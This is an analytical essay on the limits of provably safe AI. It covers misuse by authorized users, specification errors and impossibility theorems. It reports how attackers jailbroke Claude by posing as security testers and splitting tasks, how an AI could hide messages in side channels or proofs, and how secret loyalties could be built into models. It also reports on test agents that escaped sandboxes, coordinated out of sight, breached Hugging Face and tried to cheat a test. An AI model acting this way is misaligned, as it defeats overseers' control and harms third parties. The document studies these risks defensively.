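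The persuasion experiments don't supply a value for *N* either, because they show no threshold below which people are unaffected. When the AI's messages were slowed down and cut to less than a fifth of their usual length, the AI still had about 70 percent of its effect. The experiments also measure averages, while a sound model has to cover the most suggestible person who will ever use the system. Even if nobody in a sample of 76,977 had come to harm, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harm would be about one in 26,000. Among 100 million users, that would allow for nearly 4,000 cases. So *N* would be a residual claim with very little support.

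The second commenter raised a more practical objection, which is that an AI could convey information through side channels, such as how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. If an answer can arrive in any of 64 different seconds, its timing carries up to six bits, six times as much as the choice to answer or decline. Engineers could deal with the timing channel by releasing every response at a fixed time. Tools that let researchers look inside the AI would be another side channel, because the AI might put a message where they will look.

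An AI could also hide a message in the steps of a proof, even when there is only one correct answer, because there are usually many ways to prove the same thing. So only the proof checker should read the proof, and people should see just the answer. This conflicts with one of the attractions of proofs, that outsiders can audit them.

### How much work has a single right answer

Ammann accepts that her approach doesn't suit chatbots, but she gives no figure for how much valuable work has provably unique answers. Some of the company's agent's tasks do, such as totalling a set of invoices, but much of its work has no single right answer, such as replying to an angry customer, writing a marketing plan or listing candidates to interview. A specification can sometimes force uniqueness with a tie-breaking rule. For example, it could require the cheapest delivery schedule and, if several cost the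 same, the first in alphabetical order. But the AI then has to prove that no cheaper schedule exists, which can be far harder than finding a good one.

A company that accepts more than one bit could limit the agent to sixteen emails that its staff have written in advance, each of which the agent could send to any of 200 colleagues. The agent would then have 3,200 possible messages, and each would convey fewer than twelve bits. An engineer could prove that the gate lets nothing else through, so the agent could no longer compose its own arguments. It could still send the approved email that asks the finance manager to add a supplier, and choose a fraudulent supplier. Staff could also no longer ask the agent to write anything new, which may be the main reason they wanted it.

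## Harm by authorized users

An executive who tells the company's AI agent to pay a relative's firm already has the authority to give that order, and he doesn't need an AI to persuade him.

A proof about access can't stop a corrupt executive who is authorized to make a harmful request. Suppose a company proves that its gate carries out a request only if the request comes with a valid credential and the policy allows the credential's holder to make it. The gate's answer then depends on the request, the credential and the state of the system. If an honest executive and a corrupt one send the same request in the same circumstances, the gate has to allow both or refuse both. A stronger proof wouldn't help, because the gate receives no information that distinguishes the two executives.

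Authorized users who intend harm can be customers who misuse a service, insiders who help run it, or leaders who lawfully control it and set its rules. The most important difference between them is who can stop them. A developer can ban a customer, and an employer can suspend an insider, just as airlines could in principle have grounded the pilots who later crashed on purpose. But there may be nobody with authority over a leader.

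### A spying campaign run from customer accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes customers of this kind. In September 2025 the company found that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

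Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the attack. The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

A proof that only account holders could reach Claude would have stayed true throughout the campaign. Restricting the agent's actions would require control over the tools it uses. A gate could let the agent probe only computers whose owners had registered them for testing, and a program could check that without knowing anyone's intentions. But Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes that every effect passes through the verified interface, which a developer can't guarantee when the customer owns the tools. In this campaign,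 the attackers had connected Claude to tools on their own systems, and those tools carried out its commands.

Monitoring did detect the operation's sustained activity, but late. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

This is the company's own account, and it gives outsiders little to check. It is also weaker evidence about what AI adds than readers might infer from the 80 to 90 percent figure. GTG-1002 was well resourced and relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so Claude may have saved it labour rather than given it new abilities. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic adds that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale, but this case doesn't test that. GTG-1002 was not the last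 such group. A malware catalogue's entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels of the same type.

### Novices in a laboratory

Many people worry more about biology, where an AI might help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked without an instructor or written protocols. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

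The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured AI slightly. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique.

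Few participants finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So the null result is fair evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but poor evidence that they made no difference. Developers have since replaced the models several times. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

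A trial with students is even less informative about skilled people. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI because they can recognize a wrong answer and know what to ask next. The espionage campaign is consistent with this, since its operators could check what Claude told them. Anthropic judged that attackers with the right setup can now use AI agents to do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. If skill and AI do reinforce each other, the most dangerous customers may be those who were already dangerous without AI, and such a trial would not detect this.

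### Building a misuse case without a proof

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't significantly help people cause harm. Once the model can, the developer needs a control case, arguing that safeguards stop people who would abuse that help from getting it.

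Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for an imaginary AI assistant. Its top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm of a certain type above a threshold. Three subclaims support it, and all must hold:

- The assistant can raise that harm above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
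- While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, the added risk along that pathway stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here means an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, checking identities, and banning suspicious accounts.

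To support the claim about added risk, the developer hires a red team to get harmful answers out of the protected assistant and records how long each answer takes. An uplift model then converts this delay into expected harm. Suppose there are *a* attempts a year, each success does damage *D*, a share *w*(*t*) of the attempts lasts for time *t*, and an attempt of that length succeeds with probability *p*(*t*). The expected harm per year is

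*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*)*w*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards affect the result by changing *p*. If someone with an unprotected assistant would need time *t* to reach a given chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes extra time *e*, they would need *t* + *e* to reach the same chance with the protected assistant.

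This example uses invented figures. It assumes that there are ten attempts a year and that evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. Someone who gives up after three months then gets only as far as they would have in six weeks with an assistant without safeguards.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
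|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 10% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.042 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.081 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.028, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the uplift. But the result depends heavily on how many people keep trying for a year. If they made up 20 percent of attempts instead of 10, with 40 percent giving up after a month, the protected assistant would add 0.048 successes a year. The developer cannot survey would-be mass murderers about how long they would keep trying, so it has to ask experts to estimate this.

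Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. They list expert assessment as the evidence for the restriction to one pathway, for the choice of test requests and for every parameter of the uplift model. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can replace some of that judgement with data, but the data are not yet precise. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks is consistent with anything from a fall of about 30 percent in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

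Some of the assumptions look weak. The model fixes the number of attempts, although a helpful assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have started. It also treats attempts as independent, but one published jailbreak (a trick for getting past an AI system's safeguards) could help everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In their example the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which gives the developer time to restrict access. Restricting access would come too late if a few answers were enough to do the harm in days, and they leave this problem open.

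The safety case's restriction to novices is probably its weakest point. It would not cover GTG-1002, a professional group backed by a state, and it does not cover insiders. The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no one outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Neither would provide much assurance if a senior employee or the company's leadership wanted to remove the safeguards.

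### Leaders who set the rules

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many coups fail because those people refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

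Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion and hacking to build power until nobody could stop them.

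A proof that an AI system obeys only authorized users offers little protection against a leader who sets the access rules, because the proof takes those rules as given. If a president or chief executive can lawfully change the rules, he can authorize himself to give any order, including orders that help him carry out a coup. The proof would still hold, and the system's perfect obedience would make the coup easier.

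Proofs do better against secret loyalties, as long as honest people still control the gate. Moon and Varshney's proof holds whatever the AI's motives, including a secret loyalty. But a secretly loyal model could still do anything the policy allows, which for a military robot may include using weapons.

Nobody has yet staged a coup like this, so the argument that one could happen relies on reasoning about future AI. A leader would have to put the systems in place before other people realized what they were for, and rivals might have AI of their own. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI without people to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could seize power for itself. If that is right, misuse by leaders and disobedience by AI are partly the same risk, and adding them separately would count some of the harm twice.

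### What proofs can still take away

Defenders of proof can reply that the risk depends on how many people could do harm as well as on their intentions. Suppose 50 employees could each copy the model's weights or switch off its safeguards, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is about 4.9 percent. If a proof shows that only five people have this access, the chance falls to 0.5 percent. If all 50 keep their access but the system provably requires two of them to agree, harm requires at least two dishonest employees, and the chance of that is about 0.12 percent. The real figure would be higher, since a dishonest employee can recruit or deceive a colleague.

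Protecting the weights is especially valuable because the other safeguards depend on it. A thief with a copy can run the model without filters, identity checks or bans, and the delay the red team measured no longer applies. Proofs against theft and tampering would support the claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case that the safeguards will stay in place, but not the claim about novices.

Limits on actions, such as the company's spending cap or a list of permitted DNA sequences, also apply to people whom no access rule would keep out. Proofs can also protect the victims of an attack. GTG-1002 needed exploitable flaws or working credentials to get into its targets' systems, and software without such flaws would have blocked some of those ways in, whatever AI the attackers used.

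| Threat | What a proof could prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the weights or a login | Theft through the interfaces that the proof models | Flaws beneath them, and people who give credentials away |
| A customer misuses the service | Forbidden or over-limit actions by an agent that the developer hosts | Harmful advice, and actions through the customer's own tools |
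| An insider turns against the company | Changes to the safeguards by one person acting alone | Collusion, and harm within the insider's normal permissions |
| A leader abuses lawful control | Changes to the rules without the agreement of other keyholders | A leader who can replace the keyholders or run the system without the gate |

Limiting access can make it harder to guard against misuse by leaders. Cutting the number of trusted people from 50 to five makes theft less likely, but leaves fewer people who could refuse an order or warn the public. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing access to the most capable systems among several parties, auditing models for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A proof could support such an arrangement, for example by showing that no one can change the rules unless keyholders from separate institutions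 agree. Choosing those institutions and preventing a leader from capturing them all are political problems that a proof can't solve.

### Why a catalogue doesn't give the share of risk

Critics who think that most of the danger comes from people might look for support in the AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks from published lists and recorded whether each source presented the cause as a human decision or an AI's. The database has since grown, and the journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), covers 74 lists. The shares of risks attributed to each cause come from MIT Sloan for the first version and from a blog post, akesha's *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, for the latest.

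| Version | Risks listed | Caused by AI | Caused by people | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 770 | 51% | 34% | about 15% |
| April 2025 | 1,612 | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| March 2026 | 1,725 | 42% | 38% | 21% |

AI's share fell by ten points in eight months because the researchers added 22 more documents, not because AI had become safer. The "people" column is also much broader than misuse, since it includes any harmful human decision, such as an honest mistake by a developer's staff. Malicious use had its own category, which contained 16 percent of the risks in the 2025 version.

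These are shares of entries, and each entry counts once, however likely or serious the risk is. In the 2025 version, exposure to toxic content makes up 8 percent of the entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together make up 5 percent. Splitting one risk into ten entries gives it ten times the weight. The blog post treats shares of entries as shares of risk when it notes that only about a third of the listed risks are intentional and concludes that most of the danger is harm nobody set out to cause. If one entry in a catalogue of 100 has a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 99 each have a one in a million chance, that one entry accounts for about 99 percent of the risk.

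Calculating risk from the repository's more than 1,700 entries would require estimates of how often each harm is likely to occur and how much damage it would do. Clymer and colleagues had to leave those estimates to expert judgement even for a single pathway.

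## Whether the specification is right

Persuasion and misuse bypass a gate that has been proved to meet its specification. When the specification is wrong, people are harmed even though the gate works exactly as proved.

### Three ways to prove the wrong thing

The company's payment gate can go wrong in each of three ways while its proof stays correct.

The specification may leave out a hazard. Suppose it requires that name(*p*) ∈ *L* for every payment *p*, where *L* is the list of approved suppliers. The agent can then send a payment in the name of "Acme Ltd", which is on the list, to a thief's bank account. The payment satisfies the specification, which doesn't mention accounts. Requiring (name(*p*), account(*p*)) ∈ *L* would prevent this, but somebody has to think of the hazard before they can add the requirement.

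The system may also satisfy the specification trivially. Suppose the rule is that every payment in the log went to an approved supplier, written ∀*p* ∈ log: name(*p*) ∈ *L*. A gate that let every payment through and recorded none of them would satisfy this rule, because the log would be empty and any statement about all the members of an empty set is true.

Or the proof may assume an environment that doesn't exist. Suppose the gate approves a payment of *a* only if *s* + *a* ≤ £10,000, where *s* is the amount already spent today, and the proof assumes that the gate finishes one request before the next arrives. The company then runs two copies of the gate to save time. Both read that *s* is £6,000, both approve £4,000, and the agent has spent £14,000. The theorem is still true, but it only covers a company running one gate. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. No environment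 satisfies them, so "if the assumptions hold, the gate is safe" is true of any gate, even an unsafe one.

Moon and Varshney list three sources of failure for an agent behind their verified framework: the proof fails, some effect bypasses the interface, or the policy doesn't capture what people intended. Dafny, the proof checker they use, reports only the first.

### What a DNA synthesis machine would have to prove

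A long argument about DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order, shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Omohundro says anyone can buy one of these machines for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it will make, even though the smallpox sequence is public.

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They list where provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack. An AI for biochemical design would refuse any design that wasn't "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines would not run without "a proof of safety". They don't explain what the proof for the synthesis machines would have to show.

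Hatfield-Dodds takes them to mean that the machine must prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He objects that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry. On this reading, the specification is roughly "this sequence harms nobody". The residual claims, which nobody could support today, are then that the model of human biology is right and that the definition of harm is complete.

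Omohundro answers that the machine would only have to keep to a biosafety board's list of approved sequences. He suggests that the board could sign each approved sequence cryptographically, so the machine would need to check only the signature. The hardware would delete its own keys if it detected tampering. His account fits what the paper says about the machines, but the requirement for the design AI does seem to be the one Hatfield-Dodds finds absurd.

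In Omohundro's version, the specification is that the machine makes a sequence only if it is on the approved list. Engineers could plausibly prove that about the software. The board would still have to judge combinations as well as single sequences, since someone might order two harmless fragments and join them into something harmful. It would also remain unproved that nobody steals the signing keys, that the tamper detection works against a well-equipped attacker, and that the old machines without controls are out of use.

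An approved list does have a major advantage over a list of known dangers. According to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, screening against known agents and toxins will probably miss AI-generated sequences that match none of them. An approved list excludes those sequences by default. If the board forgets to include a harmless sequence, a researcher is inconvenienced, but a gap in a list of dangers could let a new pathogen through.

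But research often needs DNA sequences nobody has made before. There are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences of 200 DNA letters, so no board could list more than a tiny fraction of them in advance. Omohundro allows for a regulatory committee that approves new research, but its members would have to answer the question Hatfield-Dodds thinks science can't answer yet. They could refuse approval whenever they were unsure, which is safer but makes the machines less useful.

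The cell-entry test that Ammann proposes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* would replace some of the board's judgement with a calculation. The specification is that no pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus into a cell. If the virus codes for ten proteins and human cells have 3,000 surface proteins, the test requires 30,000 separate calculations, each covering a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

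The remaining claims are now narrower and more technical. The list *H* has to include every relevant surface protein, including variants that only some people have. The model of each interaction must never miss a real route into the cell. The test also assumes that one pair is enough to tell. HIV attaches to one surface protein and then needs a second to get in, so a test that checked only whether a single pair was sufficient could clear a virus like it. A sequence can also do harm without infecting anyone, for example by coding for a toxin.

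Ammann knows that binding to human cells is too crude a test on its own, since many useful drugs also do this. She would use it to flag sequences, then build a store of antibodies, each able to neutralize one of the flagged proteins. Machines would not make a flagged protein if no antibody could neutralize it. Laboratories would scan environmental samples for the other flagged proteins, and clinics would make the antibodies when a threat appeared. This would allow more useful research, but safety would also depend on the antibodies working in patients and reaching them in time.

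Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that a proof only moves the problem around is true of all these versions, but some move it to a place where people can check it. A virologist can look for a missing protein in *H* or a harmful sequence in *W*, but nobody knows how to check a complete model of harm to humans.

### How often specifications are at fault

Older engineering records suggest that wrong specifications are common. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz studied software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from mismatches between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings of how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. A proof that the code met the written requirements would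 not have revealed the mismatches.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's guide *Out of Control* classifies 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the stage at which the main cause arose. Specification was the largest category, ahead of design, installation, maintenance and later changes.

Neither study measures how often a specification is wrong. Lutz examined two projects from one laboratory, and testers had caught the errors before they did damage. The Health and Safety Executive chose incidents for their lessons and warns that its sample is too small to generalize from. In both studies, "specification" means an ordinary written document. Defenders of proof can argue that turning such a document into logic exposes many of its gaps, because an engineer can't formalize a sentence without deciding what it means. Formalizing the documents probably would have prevented some of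 these errors, but not those in which engineers knew what they wanted but misunderstood what the system needed.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three research systems that their developers had proved correct. They found bugs in all three, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that read files or send messages over a network. A few were in the specifications and a few in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

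Both sides can use that result. The proofs seem to have worked, since the proved parts held up when people tried to break them. As with the flaws in CE Labs' libraries, the location of the bugs is weak evidence of how much risk the proofs removed. The more useful finding is that wrong assumptions about the surrounding software outnumbered wrong specifications. But the three systems were prototypes that stored and copied data, and what a data store should do is fairly easy to state. For a system that gives advice, more of the errors would probably be in the specification.

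### Specifications written by AI

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought that the hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that it left nothing out. AI can now do much more of the coding and proving, so the specification is a larger share of the remaining work, and developers are tempted to hand that to AI as well.

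*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safety for AI agents, and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary English into a formal language for planning problems, which describes what each action requires and changes. Only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. Most translations of this kind are grammatically valid, so a verifier can prove things about them even when their meaning is wrong, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

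That figure comes from a single benchmark about planning, and models improved quickly over the years the survey covers, so the figure may well understate what current models can do. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade for certainty to seven of their nine main findings. One reviewer screened the studies, although three authors later screened the results of a new search and largely agreed with each other.

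The survey also describes a specification error unrelated to translation. Many safety rules for agents judge one action at a time, but a plan can be harmful even when every action in it looks acceptable. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, the safeguards blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is also some evidence that displacement occurs in ordinary agents not told to do harm, though it needs replication.

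Moon and Varshney's trivially true rules show how an AI-written specification can fail without anyone noticing. Their system has an AI write the safety rule before it sees the program the rule is for. They call this an information barrier. Without it, the AI might simply describe what the program already does and call that safe. Every specification then has to pass three checks:

- The text must be valid Dafny.
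- A version of the proof with its content stripped out must fail.
- A version of the proof with a plausible mistake added must fail.

Moon and Varshney ran the system four times on two small agents, with and without the barrier. One agent read files, and the barrier made little difference to its specification. The other looked up documents to answer questions, and the template for the safety rules had no field for that. With the barrier, the AI used a similar field as a stand-in, and the rule kept its content. Without the barrier, the AI could see that nothing in the template matched, so it left the field blank. The rule about that field then became true in the same way as the rule about the empty payment log.

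The blank rule passed all three checks, which tested another part of the proof, and Dafny accepted the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen, which would have caught this error. Four runs are too few to show how common such errors are, and this one arose in the comparison they designed to be weaker. But they could recognize and explain the error because they were studying specifications, and a developer who wanted the proof to go through might not have looked for it.

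### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two papers from 2026 argue that mathematics limits what anyone can verify about AI. The limits they prove are narrower than their titles suggest.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that has to decide from the code whether each may run. The programs can use unlimited time and memory. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and every decision needs evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The theorem is that no pair of rulebooks can sort every program correctly under any of these three requirements:

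| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| What the program publishes doesn't depend on a secret | No | No |
| The program eventually answers every request | No | No |

The proof rests on Turing's result that no procedure can identify every program that runs forever. For example, a program might check the even numbers above 2 in turn and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved. A rulebook that could certify every safe program of the form "search for a solution, then do something forbidden" would identify every search that never ends, which Turing showed is impossible.

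Pérez-Acle also shows that a longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because any permissive rulebook of *n* bits that makes no mistakes leaves out some acceptable program of about *n* bits. Judging only what a program does in its first *T* steps makes every requirement checkable, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs about *T* steps itself.

These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle states that they don't give a probability of harm or imply that deployed agents fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle came from programs built to cause it and was not typical of the rest. This is more reassuring about an AI that makes honest mistakes than about one trying to get a harmful program approved.

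Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes two main claims. The first is that any algorithm for certifying the safety of sufficiently general AIs, even ones that don't change, will sometimes make a mistake, fail to give an answer or take impractically long. The second is that no algorithm can tell, for every self-rewriting AI that is now safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Both claims rest mainly on Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute.

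From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This follows if he means that no single method works for all self-modifying systems, but not if he means that no individual system can both change and stay provably safe. Suppose the company's agent rewrites itself every night, changing its behaviour, but can't alter the gate. The containment proof still covers every version because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Gumbau Mezquita describes containment as a permanent sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. He also accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment.

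### Designing systems so that they can be verified

Omohundro had answered this kind of argument before either paper appeared. He wrote that people often cite Turing's result to show that software in general can't be verified, but that engineers don't need to verify software in general because they can design their systems so that a proof is possible.

The reply works well when the requirement is that a program never do something forbidden. A gatekeeper can reject every program that doesn't come with a proof of its own safety. It will reject some safe programs, including the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but it will never admit an unsafe one. Engineers can instead block the forbidden operation while the program is running, so nobody has to predict what the program will do.

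The simplest way to ensure that a program's output doesn't depend on a secret is never to give the program the secret, but this doesn't work if the task requires it. If the program must eventually answer, engineers can set a deadline and have a simple backup reply if the program misses it. That changes the specification, since the customer didn't originally ask for "a reply within a minute, possibly from the backup".

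Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. It can decide the cases in between however it likes, so it doesn't have to classify every program. How much is lost depends on how many useful programs fall outside the set. The company may lose nothing if it needs twenty kinds of report, but if it wants an agent that can write any program for any purpose, it will either lose a good deal or have to do without the guarantee.

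So the theorems don't refute the proposals for provably safe AI, most of which don't try to judge every possible program. They do count against any promise of a verifier for arbitrary AI systems. They also support the critics less than it might seem, because the theorems in both papers concern only whether a system meets a given requirement. A gatekeeper that could decide every case would still let through the payment to the thief's account, because that payment meets the requirement.

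### Conservative, public and tested specifications

The defenders mostly give practical answers to the problem of wrong specifications. Ammann says a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can mark some states of a system as off limits, with a wide margin, and leave performance to a separate specification. In a power plant, for example, the rule might keep the temperature well below the point where anything breaks. She points out that most other approaches to AI safety also have to turn human intentions into something a machine can follow. Some developers train a model on a written list of principles, but nobody can tell exactly how the list will affect the model's behaviour. A formal specification is explicit, so outsiders can read it and argue about it.

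She would also use narrow AI systems to search for surprising consequences of a draft, such as something harmful that the specification allows or something harmless that it forbids. People would then correct the draft and record the changes, as programmers do with code.

These methods catch some kinds of error much better than others.

| Error | Wide safety margins | Public reading | Search for counterexamples |
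|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard is missing | Help if the rule permits only what is known to be safe | Helps if a reader knows of the hazard | Helps if someone recognizes the example as harmful |
| The rule is trivially true | No help | Unreliable, since the rule looks normal | Very effective, since an obviously unsafe system will pass |
| The environment is wrong | Help with small errors | Helps if a reader knows the real conditions | No help if the search uses the same wrong model |

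A wide margin protects against errors in a quantity that the designers thought to measure. If the temperature limit is 50 degrees too cautious, a five-degree thermometer error matters little. But the margin doesn't protect against a chemical leak if the specification never mentions chemicals. A rule that permits only what is known to be safe also excludes dangers nobody has imagined, but it works only where people can list what is safe and do without the rest.

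Wrong assumptions about the environment need a different remedy. Ammann recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup when the data no longer match the model. Monitoring would detect the two copies of the payment gate as soon as their combined spending passed the cap, but the agent would already have spent the extra money. It wouldn't detect a difference between the model and the environment that no sensor records.

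Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist whose comment Ammann quotes, objects more basically that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require knowing perfectly how much one doesn't know. He is right about a complete guarantee, but his objection is weaker against a specification for a narrow system that shuts down when conditions become unfamiliar. Shutting down must itself be safe, as it usually is for a factory but not for an aircraft in flight.

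Searching for counterexamples is probably the most promising of these methods, because AI can generate them in huge numbers. But it still depends on people recognizing bad cases. If an AI shows the finance manager a payment meant for Acme going to an account that isn't Acme's, he will see the problem at once. But if it shows a biologist a new sequence that passes the cell-entry test, she may have no way to tell whether it is a counterexample.

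## Where the AI incidents of 2026 began

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real computer systems or people. These incidents are a small test of which safety-case claims fail first, and therefore of the critics' premise that most of the risk involves people and meaning.

The incidents can be sorted by whether an action crossed a boundary that a proof could in principle cover, whether the boundary was configured as its designers assumed, and whether a person authorized the action or overlooked it.

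### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, without the safeguards it applies for customers, in sandboxes with no internet access. The sandboxes had one deliberate opening, a shared service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

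METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. This didn't help them on the test, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scoring program didn't make.

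The message board and the attack depended on different failures. Agents first left notes for each other in May through the package service, which OpenAI had given them access to, and OpenAI's technical report confirms that this took no exploit. METR understands that the service isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. A proof that agents could reach nothing except the package service would therefore have stayed true while they used it to organize. To rule out the messages, the specification would have had to require that nothing one agent did could affect what another saw. The seL4 proof establishes a similar property for programs in separate partitions.

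OpenAI did mean to forbid internet access. But a proof about the sandbox alone would have assumed that the package service worked only as intended. On 9 July, an agent took control of the machine that ran its sandbox, and the network controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet. It reached the internet only through the package service. To prove that the agents were contained, an engineer would have had to verify that service too, or replace it with something simple enough to verify. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment.

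People also missed chances to stop the agents. One team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

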